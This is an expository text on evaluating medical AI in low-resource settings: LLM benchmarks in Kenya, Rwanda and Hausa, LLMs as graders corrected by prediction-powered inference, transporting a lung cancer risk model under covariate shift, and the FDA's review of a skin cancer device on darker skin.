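A clinic that can't run a trial may look at a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a marking scheme. Many medical benchmarks use exam questions from rich countries, which contain little about African diseases or drug shortages. *AfriMed-QA* (Olatunji, Nimo and colleagues, 2024) offers an alternative, with 15,275 questions from more than 500 contributors in 16 countries, according to *KGARevion* (2024), a paper that uses it. Translating an existing benchmark is cheaper, and *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026) tests 56 models in languages including Swahili, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu. But translated questions test only whether a model can handle the language, because they still cover the diseases and drugs of the place where they were written.

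*Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with a group of Kenyan doctors, most with less than a year's experience, on 507 cases from a set written by 145 Kenyan nurses. Experienced Kenyan family physicians graded the answers on 11 criteria without knowing which came from doctors and which from models. For agreement with medical guidelines, the doctors averaged 2.9 out of 5 and the models 4.3 to 4.7. OpenAI's o3 scored highest on most criteria, including fit with local culture and resources (4.9, against 4.3 for the doctors).

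For the low-resource-language benchmark in *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026) collected 5,609 questions that community health workers in Rwanda had recorded in Kinyarwanda. Local clinicians graded answers to 506 of them. In English, Gemini-2 averaged 4.56 out of 5 and GPT-4o 4.53, and Gemini-2 beat local general practitioners by an average of 0.83 points. In Kinyarwanda, four models scored an average of 0.15 points lower than in English but still beat the clinicians. A fifth, Meditron-70B, produced nothing usable.

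Performance can drop much more in smaller models when the language changes. *Safety That Does Not Transfer* (2026) compares answers to clinical questions in English and in Hausa, a major language of northern Nigeria. For five models that a clinic could run on its own equipment, graders judged 5% of the English answers and 38% of the Hausa answers harmful. The one frontier model, among the strongest available, gave no harmful answers in either language. Some of the small models didn't reply in Hausa, and one often answered in Swahili. A clinic with a poor internet connection may have to use a small model, and the frontier model's results don't show whether that small model is safe.

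Published scores are also for older models. *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers' Responses to Patient Inquiries* (Munnee, Malumi and colleagues, November 2026) tested ChatGPT-3.5. The Kenyan and Rwandan benchmarks used models from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones would probably score higher. But the models tested were already near the top of the scale, and the Penda trial of GPT-4o, one of the two top scorers on the Rwandan benchmark, found no clear benefit to patients. The benchmark cases were complete written questions, whereas in a clinic the clinician may not have asked about the symptom that matters.

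### Another model as the grader

Rwandan clinicians received $9.17 for each answer they graded. Even at a tenth of that price, if each of Rwanda's roughly 60,000 community health workers asked one question every working day, having clinicians grade the answers would cost over $13 million a year. In *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026) therefore had five language models grade the Rwandan answers, using the clinicians' marking scheme and four graded examples. The most expensive model cost about $0.12 per answer.

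Simple agreement between a machine and clinicians can mislead. Suppose a machine and a panel of clinicians grade the same 100 answers as pass or fail, with these invented results:

| | Clinicians pass | Clinicians fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine passes | 75 | 11 | 86 |
| Machine fails | 3 | 11 | 14 |
| Total | 78 | 22 | 100 |

They agree on 86 answers. But a machine that passed everything would agree on 78 without reading a word. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement, $p_o$, with the agreement expected by chance, $p_e$:

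$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Chance agreement is 0.86 × 0.78 + 0.14 × 0.22, or 0.70, so kappa is (0.86 − 0.70)/(1 − 0.70), or about 0.53. The machine that passes everything has a kappa of 0, and perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1.

Williams and colleagues measured agreement with a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily. It averaged 0.32 between pairs of clinicians and 0.22 between a machine and a clinician. They also checked whether each machine's average score on each criterion fell within 0.2 points of the clinicians' average. The best machine, Claude-4.1-Opus, passed on four of the 11 criteria. Gemini-2.5-Pro was much too lenient and GPT-5 much too harsh. A weighted average of several machines' scores passed on five, but the researchers chose the weights to fit the same clinicians' scores, which inflates the result.

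All five machines graded demographic bias poorly, giving almost every answer a perfect score when the clinicians did not. Most also scored long answers more generously than the clinicians did. Four of the five gave scores that were further from the clinicians' in Kinyarwanda, though the change was uncertain for Gemini. Machine grading is therefore least reliable where experts are scarce and clinics most need a substitute for them.

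Korom and colleagues had two OpenAI models grade every visit in the Nairobi study. In judging whether a history contained an error, GPT-4.1 agreed with a physician about as well as a second physician did (kappa 0.28 versus 0.26). But its estimates of the tool's effect differed from the physicians'.

| Errors in | Reduction, physicians' grades | Reduction, GPT-4.1's grades |
|---|---|---|
| History | 32% (22–41) | 47% (43–50) |
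| Tests | 10% (1–19) | 10% (7–13) |
| Diagnosis | 16% (7–24) | 19% (16–23) |
| Treatment | 13% (7–18) | 22% (19–24) |

The machine's intervals are narrow because it graded so many visits, but for history and treatment they lie entirely above the physicians'. Korom and colleagues suggest this may be because AI Consult is a language model that checks notes, so clinicians who learn to pass its checks may write notes that another language model grades highly, whether or not care has improved.

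### Correcting the machine with a few expert grades

Prediction-powered inference uses the expert grades to measure the machine's average error and then removes it. If the machine grades *N* answers and clinicians also grade a random *n* of them, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\text{machine}_i+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(\text{clinician}_j-\text{machine}_j)$$

with a pass counted as 1 and a fail as 0. Suppose the machine passes 84% of 5,000 answers, and the 100 answers in the table above are the ones that clinicians also graded. On those, the machine passes 86% and the clinicians 78%, so the machine is 8 points too generous. The corrected estimate is 84% − 8 points, or 76%. *Prediction-Powered Inference* proves that such intervals are valid without any assumption about how the machine works, whereas SSME needs scores to mean the same thing in every group.

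The standard error comes from the two averages:

$$SE^2=\frac{\text{variance of the gap}}{n}+\frac{\text{variance of the machine's grades}}{N}$$

The gap is −1 for the 11 answers that only the machine passed, +1 for the three that only the clinicians passed, and 0 for the other 86. Its variance is 0.14 − 0.08², or 0.134. The variance of the machine's grades is 0.84 × 0.16, also about 0.134. The standard error is √(0.134/100 + 0.134/5,000), or 3.7 points, and the second term is negligible. The 100 expert grades alone would give 78% with a standard error of √(0.78 × 0.22/100), or 4.1 points.

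So 5,000 machine grades add the equivalent of only 26 expert grades. The gain is small because the method replaces the variance of the clinicians' grades (0.172) with the variance of the gap (0.134). With 14 disagreements in 100, the gap varies nearly as much as the grades do. In the next table, the clinicians' pass rate stays at 78% and the machine's disagreement rate varies.

| Disagreements, of 100 | Machine passes, of 100 | Standard error | Expert grades giving the same precision |
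|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80 | 1.5 points | 770 |
| 8 | 86 | 2.8 points | 225 |
| 14 | 86 | 3.7 points | 126 |
| 18 | 86 | 4.2 points | 97 |
| 24 | 86 | 4.9 points | 73 |

With 18 or more disagreements, adding the machine's grades makes the estimate worse than using the expert grades alone. In general, Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) show in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* that when experts grade only a small share of the cases, the method helps if the covariance between the two sets of grades is more than half the variance of the machine's grades. A constant error does no harm, so on a five-point scale, a machine that always marked exactly one point too high would be as useful as a perfect one.

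Multiplying the machine's grades by a weight between 0 and 1 avoids the losses. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation* (2026) applies this method to the grading of text. A weight of 0 ignores the machine's grades, and a weight of 1 gives the formula above. In the example, the best weight is about 0.64, which gives an estimate of 77% with a standard error of 3.5 points, as precise as 142 expert grades alone. Unlimited machine grades would raise that only to 144. The limit is *n*/(1 − *r*²), where *r* is the correlation between machine and clinician, here 0.55. In Rwanda, the average rank correlation between machines and clinicians was 0.24. If *r* were that low, 100 expert grades plus unlimited machine grades would be as precise as about 106 expert grades alone.

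A clinic should also compare prices. At Rwandan rates, 5,000 grades from the most expensive machine would cost about $590, while 42 more expert grades, the most the machine could replace in this example, would cost about $385. A cheaper machine, or one that agreed with the clinicians more often, could cost less than the expert grades it replaced.

The correction is only valid if the clinicians grade a random sample of the cases the machine grades. If all 100 answers were in English and many of the 5,000 were in Kinyarwanda, the 8-point correction could be wrong for the Kinyarwanda ones, and each language would need its own expert grades. Similarly, if GPT-4.1 grades notes written with AI Consult more generously, analysts have to measure its error separately in each group before they compare the groups' error rates. A clinic also cannot use the same 100 answers to choose the machine grader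 or adjust its instructions, because the gap between the machine's grades and the clinicians' would then look smaller and steadier than it is.

With very few expert grades, the formula can badly understate the uncertainty. Suppose clinicians grade ten answers in a minority language and the machine agrees on all ten. The formula then takes the variance of the gap as zero and gives a standard error of half a point. But zero disagreements in ten is compatible with a true disagreement rate of up to 31%.

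## A lung cancer model in a population with no recorded outcomes

A Kenyan clinic can pay a physician to grade ten answers, but a clinic that wants to use a lung cancer risk model may have no outcomes to check it against, because these models predict who will be diagnosed over the next several years. A clinic that starts keeping records today will wait years for its first results. Meanwhile, it has many models to choose from. AJMC (2026) reports on a review that found 91 studies of such models published since January 2020, and Canadian screening programmes began using one model to select people in 2022.

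The clinic does know its patients' ages and smoking histories. A group of statisticians, mostly at Brown and Harvard, has worked out how to combine that information with outcomes recorded elsewhere.

### A trial with outcomes and a survey without them

Morrison, Gatsonis and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Estimation of Loss-Based Measures of Model Performance under Covariate Shift*, used data from the National Lung Screening Trial, which compared CT scans with chest X-rays in heavy smokers. They took 25,825 participants from the CT group, built a logistic regression on half of them and kept the other half for testing. The model uses nine characteristics, including age, race, education and how long and how heavily the person has smoked, to predict whether someone will be diagnosed with lung cancer within six years.

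The target population was every American who would have qualified for the trial: people aged 55 to 74 who had smoked the equivalent of a pack a day for 30 years and either still smoked or had quit within the past 15 years. A national health survey called NHANES, designed to represent Americans living outside institutions, included 189 such people in 2009–2010. The survey records each person's characteristics once and doesn't follow anyone up, so it has no lung cancer diagnoses. Its participants were less educated and more racially diverse than the trial's.

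The trial's outcomes can stand in for the missing ones under two conditions:

- The outcome *Y* depends on the measured characteristics *X* in the same way in both populations, as under covariate shift.
- Every type of person in the target has some chance of appearing in the source. Statisticians call this positivity.

An analyst can look for gaps in positivity by comparing characteristics. Nobody can test the first condition without outcomes from the target.

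Neither condition requires a good model. Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh (2021) show in *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population* that the method gives the right error even for a badly built model, because it only needs some true relationship between *X* and *Y* that both populations share. They call a characteristic associated with larger or smaller errors a "prediction error modifier". If such a characteristic is more common in the target than in the source, the source's average error is wrong for the target.

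### Three ways to estimate the missing error

Suppose software gives wrong answers for 10% of patients in group A and 30% in group B. The hospital that tested it had 1,000 patients, 800 from group A and 200 from group B, and counted 80 + 60 = 140 errors, or 14%. A clinic has 200 patients with no recorded outcomes, 60 from group A and 140 from group B. The software's error rate there should be 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 30%, or 24%.

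The most direct estimator learns from the source how error depends on characteristics, predicts the error for each target patient, and averages the predictions. If $\hat h(X)$ is the predicted error (the "loss") and $n_0$ the number of target patients,

$$\hat\psi_{\text{average}}=\frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{\text{target}}\hat h(X_i)$$

For the clinic this is (60 × 0.10 + 140 × 0.30)/200, or 24%.

The reweighting estimator uses the source patients' actual errors, $L_i$, and makes each patient count in proportion to the odds that someone with those characteristics belongs to the target:

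$$\hat\psi_{\text{weight}}=\frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{\text{source}}\hat o(X_i)\,L_i,\qquad \hat o(X)=\frac{\Pr(\text{target}\mid X)}{\Pr(\text{source}\mid X)}$$

Group A has 60 target patients and 800 source patients, so its odds are 60/800, or 0.075. Group B's odds are 140/200, or 0.7. The estimate is (80 × 0.075 + 60 × 0.7)/200, again 24%. The analyst can get the odds for two groups by counting patients, but with nine characteristics, the analyst fits a model to predict which population each person came from.

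Either the error model or the odds model may be wrong, so the doubly robust estimator uses both. It starts from the average of the predicted errors and adds a weighted correction from the source patients, whose real errors are known:

$$\hat\psi_{\text{DR}}=\frac{1}{n_0}\left[\sum_{\text{target}}\hat h(X_i)+\sum_{\text{source}}\hat o(X_i)\left(L_i-\hat h(X_i)\right)\right]$$

Prediction-powered inference corrects machine grades in much the same way. If the error model predicts a 14% error rate for everyone, the source patients in group B have 32 more errors than predicted and those in group A have 32 fewer. The correction is (32 × 0.7 − 32 × 0.075)/200, or 10 points, which brings the estimate back to 24%.

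| Error model | Odds model | Average | Reweighting | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 24% | 24% | 24% |
| ignores groups | right | 14% | 24% | 24% |
| right | ignores groups | 24% | 14% | 24% |
| ignores groups | ignores groups | 14% | 14% | 14% |

Morrison and colleagues found the same pattern in 1,000 simulated datasets. The source's own error was 12% too low on average. The doubly robust estimate was accurate when at least one of its two models was right and biased when both were wrong. In practice both models are approximations, but the estimator still helps because its bias depends on the product of their errors, which is very small when both errors are small.

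### What a thousand source patients are worth

Reweighting costs precision. To make the hospital's 1,000 patients resemble the clinic's, each patient in group A counts as 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 of a person and each in group B as 0.7/0.2 = 3.5. The usual approximation for the effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum w_i\right)^2}{\sum w_i^2}=\frac{1{,}000^2}{800\times0.375^2+200\times3.5^2}\approx 390$$

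The estimate of 24% is therefore about as precise as one based on 390 of the clinic's own patients. Most of the information comes from the 200 patients in group B, although group A has 800.

Real weights can be far more uneven, and a few people can then dominate the result, so analysts often cap the largest weights. *Comparing Lung Cancer Screening Strategies in a Nationally Representative US Population*, which extended the trial's effect on deaths to the whole country, capped them at the 99th percentile. Capping adds bias. For example, if the clinic capped group B's weight at 2, the effective sample size would rise to 537, but the estimated error would fall to 21.4%, part of the way back to the hospital's figure.

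### Results for Americans eligible for screening

Morrison and colleagues measured error with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 for cancer, 0 for none). Lower scores are better. A 5% prediction scores 0.0025 for a person who stays free of cancer and 0.9025 for one who gets it.

| Estimator | Brier score, US eligible population | Standard error |
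|---|---|---|
| Average of predicted loss | 0.049 | 0.0049 |
| Reweighting | 0.052 | 0.0075 |
| Doubly robust | 0.049 | 0.0067 |

All three estimates were substantially higher than the score in the trial. Reweighting had a standard error 53% larger than averaging, as if it had used less than half as much data. The researchers also split the trial's participants into an artificial source and an artificial target whose outcomes they knew. In this test, the three estimates came close to the true score, unlike the unadjusted one. This confirms that the method works when the first condition holds, but the researchers ensured that it held by how they split the data.

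In a larger analysis, Steingrimsson, Wen and colleagues (*Interpretable meta-analysis of model or marker performance*, 2024) combined the chest X-ray groups of two trials, 40,559 people in all, and applied the results to 219 NHANES participants from 2003–2004, who represent about 8.5 million Americans. They used trial data to set the cut-off for flagging someone.

| Measure | The two trials | US eligible population (doubly robust) |
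|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Sensitivity | 61% | 84% |
| Specificity | 67% | 41% |
| Positive predictive value | 9.7% | 11.1% |
| Brier score | 0.054 | 0.082 |

The AUC barely changes, but these figures imply that the same cut-off flags 34% of the trial participants and 61% of the eligible population. A programme that planned its scanning capacity from the trials would have to scan nearly twice as many people as it expected. The figures also imply that about 5% of trial participants and 8% of the eligible population get lung cancer within six years. The Brier score looks worse in the eligible population mostly because cancer is more common there. Giving everyone their population's average risk would score about 0.051 in the trials and 0.074 in the eligible population.

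The two analyses estimate Brier scores of 0.049 and 0.082 for Americans who meet the same entry criteria, a larger gap than their standard errors can explain. They tested different models, adjusted for different characteristics and used surveys six years apart. The later paper included diabetes, emphysema, heart disease and high blood pressure, which the earlier model left out. Any of these differences could contribute to the gap, and the standard errors don't account for them. Only recorded outcomes could show which estimate is more accurate.

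### Ranking, and why a sound model scores differently in two groups

The AUC needs its own version of the method because it compares pairs of people. Li, Gatsonis and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating the area under the ROC curve when transporting a prediction model*, developed three estimators that parallel those for the Brier score. The reweighting version takes every pair of a case *i* and a non-case *j* in the source and multiplies their odds:

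$$\widehat{\text{AUC}}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\hat o(X_i)\,\hat o(X_j)\,I(r_i>r_j)}{\sum_{i,j}\hat o(X_i)\,\hat o(X_j)}$$

Here *r* is the predicted risk, and *I* is 1 if the case has the higher risk and 0 otherwise. Multiplying the odds makes uneven weights more uneven. In the example, a pair from group B counts 87 times as much as a pair from group A. *Inferential Evaluation of Surrogate-Derived Models under Covariate Shift* (2026) extends the approach to the whole curve of sensitivity against false alarms, which a programme could use to choose a cut-off for the target population.

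The lung cancer model may still predict well for the wider population, even though its sensitivity and specificity change in the table. If a model correctly assigns everyone a risk of either 2% or 20% and flags those at 20%, its sensitivity and specificity will still change when the proportion of people at 20% changes.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People at 2% risk | 800 | 300 |
| People at 20% risk | 200 | 700 |
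| Sensitivity | 71% | 96% |
| Specificity | 83% | 34% |
| AUC | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Positive predictive value | 20% | 20% |

Group 2 simply has more people at high risk. Pfohl and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that equal performance across groups is an unreliable sign of fairness when the groups differ in risk. Making the two sensitivities equal would require different cut-offs, so people with the same risk would get different treatment. They recommend stating what is thought to cause the differences between groups, then comparing the groups after adjusting for those causes, for instance by weighting. If the way people entered the data also differs between groups, even an adjusted comparison can mislead unless the analyst knows how it differs.

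A simple form of adjustment is to compare groups within narrower bands. *Fairness Evaluation of Risk Estimation Models for Lung Cancer Screening* (2025) compares people with and without a high school education in two age bands. At a cut-off that found 90% of cancers overall, specificity among people aged 61 or under was 52% for those with a high school education and 42% for those without. Among older people, it was 40% and 33%. Age alone doesn't explain the gap, but heavier smoking among the less educated in each band still could.

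### If the same characteristics carry a different risk

If the software is wrong for 45% of the clinic's patients in group B instead of 30%, the clinic's true error rate is 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 45%, or 34.5%. All three estimators still give 24%, with the same standard errors, because the hospital's records and the clinic's list of characteristics are the same in both cases.

A sensitivity analysis asks how large such a hidden difference would have to be to change the conclusion. Steingrimsson, Robertson and Dahabreh (2023), in *Sensitivity analysis for studies transporting prediction models*, assume that among people with the same characteristics, the odds of the outcome in the target are $e^{\eta}$ times those in the source:

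$$\frac{\Pr(Y=1\mid X,\text{target})}{\Pr(Y=0\mid X,\text{target})}=e^{\eta}\,\frac{\Pr(Y=1\mid X,\text{source})}{\Pr(Y=0\mid X,\text{source})}$$

If η is 0, the first condition holds. The analyst cannot determine η from the data, so they repeat the estimate over a range of values of η. In the example, the outcome can be whether the software made an error.

| Odds of error at the clinic, relative to the hospital | Group A | Group B | Clinic overall |
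|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 18% | 14% |
| 1 | 10% | 30% | 24% |
| 1.5 | 14% | 39% | 32% |
| 2 | 18% | 46% | 38% |

If the clinic will accept an error rate of up to 30%, the software no longer meets that limit once the odds reach 1.38 times the hospital's. The clinic can discuss whether a difference of that size is plausible more easily than it can discuss η. The method applies the same multiplier to every group, so an analyst who distrusts only the figure for group B would have to vary that group alone.

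The researchers suggest setting the range from what is known about how common the outcome is. They demonstrated this on a heart surgery study, using patients who had declined to be randomised as the source and randomised patients as the target. Ten-year mortality in the source was 18.6%. They considered rates from half to twice that, which meant multiplying the odds by 0.39 to 3.5, and the estimated Brier score ranged from 0.11 to 0.27. That range may be discouragingly wide, but a single estimate with an interval covering only sampling error would understate the uncertainty.

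If the cancer rate in the target population is known, one value of η reproduces it. A cancer registry might supply the rate, but registries usually count cancers in a whole population, and a screening model needs the rate among heavy smokers. Where nobody has recorded cancers, the rate is unknown and the analysis has to use a range.

Several source studies allow a partial check of the assumptions. After adjustment, each study should give the same predicted risk for the same type of person. If they disagree, at least one assumption is wrong, although the data can't show which. Even if they agree, all of them may differ from the target population in the same way.

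Few applied studies seem to go this far. *When, why and how are estimated effects transported between populations*, a review of 20 studies that applied treatment effects from one population to another, found that 12 reported a sensitivity analysis. Many of these 12 varied how they handled missing data, which characteristics they included or which estimator they used. Such checks can show that a result depends on these choices, but they can't reveal a cause of disease that nobody measured.

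### Measuring how different the new patients are

Before trusting any estimate, a clinic can check how much its patients differ from those in the development sample. Debray, Vergouwe and colleagues (2015), in *A new framework to enhance the interpretation of external validation studies*, do this with a membership model, a logistic regression that predicts which of two samples a person came from. If its AUC is near 0.5, the samples are alike and a validation tests only reproducibility. A higher AUC means the samples differ more, which makes the validation a harder test.

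Their example was a model for diagnosing blood clots in the leg, built on 1,295 patients and tested on three other samples. The membership AUCs for those samples were 0.56 (interval 0.54 to 0.59), 0.71 and 0.68. The model performed adequately in all three, but only the last two results are good evidence about transportability. In the invented example, group membership alone gives an AUC of 0.75, so the clinic differs from the hospital more than any of these samples differed from the original.

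Debray and colleagues include the outcome in the membership model, which a clinic without outcomes can't do. If the outcome is left out, the membership model is the same one that supplies the odds for reweighting, so the clinic can compute its AUC without fitting another model. An AUC near 1 also indicates a positivity problem, since it means that hardly anyone in the source resembles the target. With very few patients, the model can overfit and make the samples look more different than they are.

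A single number for a population can still hide differences between its patients. In *Rethinking external validation for the target population*, Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026) instead score each patient. They use the development data to train an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a patient's record into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild it. The network rebuilds records less accurately for patients unlike those in the development data, so the error measures how unusual a patient is. The developer can share the trained network without sharing anyone's records.

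Researchers tested a model of 30-day mortality on 10,693 patients from five Dutch hospitals who had a heart valve replaced through a catheter. They used internal-external cross-validation, leaving out each hospital in turn. Four of the five tests gave a worse Brier score than internal validation. Reweighting the held-out patients to match those in the development hospitals shrank or removed the gap in three of the four. The gap remained at hospital 5. One possible reason is that surgeons there went in through the groin in 56% of cases, compared with 80% to 95% elsewhere.

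In every hospital, the model did much worse on unfamiliar patients than on familiar ones. The researchers suggest using the model but withholding its predictions for unfamiliar patients in hospitals that have few of them, and adapting the model in hospitals that have many. The comparison may exaggerate the difference in performance, because unfamiliar patients may also be sicker, and a higher death rate raises the Brier score even when the predicted risks are right. It also relies on few deaths, with only about 45 across the two groups in hospital 5.

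A clinic with no recorded outcomes can't measure the model's performance on either group, but it can run the autoencoder on its patients and count how many are unfamiliar. If half are unfamiliar, there is very little evidence to support the estimates in this section.

### Working from a table of percentages

Many communities can't or won't hand over individual records. The two-trial method needs them, and Steingrimsson and colleagues list a version for summary data as future work. A common approach in related problems is to choose weights for the source patients so that their weighted averages match the target's published averages, while keeping the weights as equal as possible. The weights then have the form

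$$w_i\propto e^{\lambda_1x_{1i}+\lambda_2x_{2i}+\cdots}$$

with one λ for each characteristic to match. A developer can do this with its own data and a table from the community, so no patient records have to move.

In the screening trial, 9.3% of participants had diabetes, compared with 20.3% in the NHANES sample. Matching on diabetes alone would count each trial participant with diabetes as 2.18 people and each one without it as 0.88. Heart disease was also less common in the trial, at 12.2% compared with 28.0% in NHANES. If the two diseases were unrelated, matching on both would reduce the effective sample size of 1,000 trial participants to about 710.

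The table doesn't show how many people have both diseases. Suppose the software is wrong for 40% of people with both and 10% of everyone else. If the diseases are unrelated, 5.7% of the target has both and the overall error is 11.7%. If everyone with diabetes also has heart disease, the error is 16.1%. The weights carry over the pattern of overlap from the source, which is a further assumption about the new population. A community can remove part of the guesswork by publishing how often its most important risk factors occur together, as well as their separate totals.

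### People the trial never enrolled

Both lung cancer studies avoided the positivity problem by limiting the target population to people who met the trial's entry criteria. Their estimates therefore don't cover younger or lighter smokers, although US screening recommendations have since lowered both the starting age and the minimum smoking history. The source data contain no patients comparable to the people the trial excluded. A regression will still produce predictions for them by extrapolating, but its output won't show that it has done so.

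Evaluators can instead give a range for the software's error rate at the clinic. If 20% of the clinic's patients belong to a group C that the hospital never treated, and the software has an error rate of 24% on the other 80%, its overall error rate lies between 19%, if it is always right for group C, and 39%, if it is always wrong for them.

Broad categories can also hide the fact that a type of person is missing from the trial. Morrison and colleagues' model records race as Black, White, Hispanic or other. People from a remote Indigenous community would fall under "other", along with everyone in the trial who fitted none of the first three labels. Positivity would formally hold because the trial included people in that category, even if none of them came from a community like this one.

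Unmeasured causes violate the first condition. The model's inputs include smoking but not radon in houses, smoke from indoor stoves or work in a mine, all of which can cause lung cancer. If these exposures are common in the community and rare among trial participants, people in the community will have a higher risk than trial participants with identical records. An autoencoder would not detect the difference, because the records are the same.

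Differences in screening may also change the outcome. The trial participants in Morrison and colleagues' study had CT scans, which find some cancers years early and some that would never have caused illness. A population that rarely gets scanned will have fewer diagnoses at the same underlying risk. Their estimate therefore applies to an eligible population screened the way the trial screened its participants. It may suit a planned screening programme but not a clinic without a scanner.

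A modest number of local outcomes would be more informative than further adjustment. By the formula from the Perth retinal study, about 61 patients from group B with known answers are enough to distinguish an error rate of 45% from one of 30% four times in five. Lung cancer outcomes take longer to collect. If a clinic followed 500 eligible people for six years and 5% developed the disease, it would record about 25 cancers. If that matched the prediction, the interval around the ratio of observed to expected cases would run from 0.68 to 1.47. The clinic would therefore probably notice if its patients had twice the predicted risk, but not if their risk was 25% higher than predicted.

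## A skin cancer device and twelve melanomas in darker skin

In January 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had to judge whether a skin cancer device worked in people with darker skin, but the main study included only twelve melanomas from them. The FDA authorised the device for sale, put a caution on its label and ordered the manufacturer to collect more data.

DermaSensor is a handheld device for doctors who are not dermatologists. The doctor touches its tip to a mole or patch that already looks suspicious. The device shines white light into the skin and records the light that scatters back at 47 wavelengths. Cancer alters this pattern, partly by changing the size of cell nuclei. A machine-learning algorithm compares the pattern with those from earlier patients. The screen then shows either "Monitor" or "Investigate Further" with a score from 1 to 10, which helps the doctor decide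 whether to send the patient to a dermatologist. The device is authorised for patients aged 40 and over.

The device looks for three cancers: basal cell carcinoma, squamous cell carcinoma and melanoma. Melanoma is the rarest of the three but the most likely to spread and kill, so missing one is the worst mistake the device can make.

### Who was in the data

The Fitzpatrick scale sorts people into six types by how their skin reacts to the sun. The table combines the figures for each type from the FDA's decision summary, which Innolitics has reposted. The last column counts severely atypical moles as melanomas, as the FDA did. Pathologists often disagree about these moles.

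| Type | Reaction to the sun | People in training data | People in tuning data | People in main study | Melanomas the device caught in main study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | always burns, never tans | 67 | 64 | 99 | 10 of 10 |
| II | always burns, tans minimally | 332 | 160 | 278 | 11 of 12 |
| III | sometimes burns mildly, tans evenly | 244 | 91 | 352 | 11 of 14 |
| IV | burns minimally, always tans well | 46 | 50 | 148 | 4 of 5 |
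| V | very rarely burns, tans very easily | 8 | 54 | 110 | 5 of 6 |
| VI | never burns | 3 | 16 | 18 | 1 of 1 |

The developers trained the algorithm on 700 people whose skin type they knew, and only 11 of them had type V or VI. The tuning data, which they used to adjust the algorithm before the main study, added another 70.

The scale is only a rough guide to skin colour. In the main study, 276 people had types IV to VI, but only 29 of all 1,005 participants identified as anything other than White, so at least 247 of the 276 were White. Only seven people in the study were Black. The results for types IV to VI mostly describe White people who tan easily, so they provide even less evidence about Black patients than the twelve melanomas suggest.

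The study also excluded lesions on the palms and soles and under the nails, which are common sites for melanoma in people with dark skin. The label warns that nobody has tested the device in these places.

### Ten melanomas against eight

Thirty primary care doctors at 22 sites in the United States and Australia enrolled the 1,005 participants, who had 1,579 suspicious lesions. The doctors assessed each lesion, scanned it with the device without seeing the result, and took a biopsy. Pathologists found 224 high-risk lesions, meaning one of the three cancers or a severely atypical mole. The device flagged 214 of them, a sensitivity of 95.5%, compared with 83.0% for the doctors. Its specificity was 20.7%, compared with 54.2% for the doctors, so it advised further investigation for about four of every five harmless lesions.

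Of the twelve melanomas in skin types IV to VI, the device flagged ten and the doctors eight. All twelve patients had a biopsy anyway, so none of the misses left a cancer untreated. The FDA called the data "suggestive of a margin of safety" between the device and the doctors.

With numbers this small, the exact method gives the most dependable confidence interval, because it uses the probability of every possible count. If the device's true sensitivity is *p*, the chance that it catches ten or more of twelve melanomas is the left side of this equation:

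$$\sum_{k=10}^{12}\binom{12}{k}\,p^{k}(1-p)^{12-k}=0.025$$

The solution, *p* = 0.52, is the lower end of the 95% interval. At any lower sensitivity, the device would have less than a 2.5% chance of catching ten or more of the melanomas. The upper end, 0.98, is the sensitivity at which it would have a 2.5% chance of catching ten or fewer. The device might therefore miss anywhere from one in fifty to nearly half of the melanomas in these skin types. The same method gives an interval of 35% to 90% for the doctors' sensitivity.

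The device and the doctors assessed the same lesions, so overlapping intervals do not show whether one was better. As with the eyes in Perth, only the lesions on which they disagreed can show that. The device missed two melanomas and the doctors missed four, so they could have missed none, one or two of the same ones.

| Melanomas both missed | Only the device caught | Only the doctors caught | p-value |
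|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 2 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.50 |

The p-values come from the same coin-toss test as in Perth. In the case most favourable to the device, it disagreed with the doctors on two melanomas and was right both times. Two coin tosses land the same way half the time, so the p-value is 0.5. Even a perfect device could not have reached a significant result, because the doctors missed only four melanomas, and four disagreements, all in the device's favour, give a p-value of 0.125. It takes at least six such disagreements to get below 0.05.

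If the true sensitivities were 83% and 67%, a study would need about 45 to 140 melanomas to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, depending on how often the device and the doctors miss the same ones.

Catching ten of the twelve melanomas is less impressive because the device also flagged 236 of the 321 benign lesions (74%) in the same skin types in the FDA's melanoma table. A device that flagged 74% of lesions at random would catch at least ten of twelve melanomas about 35% of the time. Across all the lesions in the study, the device did much better than chance, with an AUC of 0.79, but its results on the twelve melanomas alone do not show that it beats chance.

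The FDA also had a study in which 77 primary care doctors looked at images of lesions, decided whether to refer each patient, and decided again after seeing the device's result. For all 25 melanomas in the set, the share of decisions to refer rose from 69% to 75%. For the five melanomas in types IV and V, it fell from 56% to 52%. The drop came from the two type IV melanomas, for which referrals fell from 73% to 58%. Five lesions are too few to show that the device makes doctors worse at assessing darker skin. But the FDA wrote that the device had improved doctors' performance in patients of types I to VI, even though its own table shows the drop in referrals for type IV melanomas and the set contained no type VI melanomas.

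### The rule of three

The main study set a sensitivity of 90% as its benchmark, roughly what dermatologists achieve. The smallest sample that could show a sensitivity above 90% is one in which the device misses nothing. If its true miss rate is *m*, the chance that it catches *n* melanomas in a row is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. The highest miss rate compatible with such a run, at 95% confidence, is the one at which this chance is 5%:

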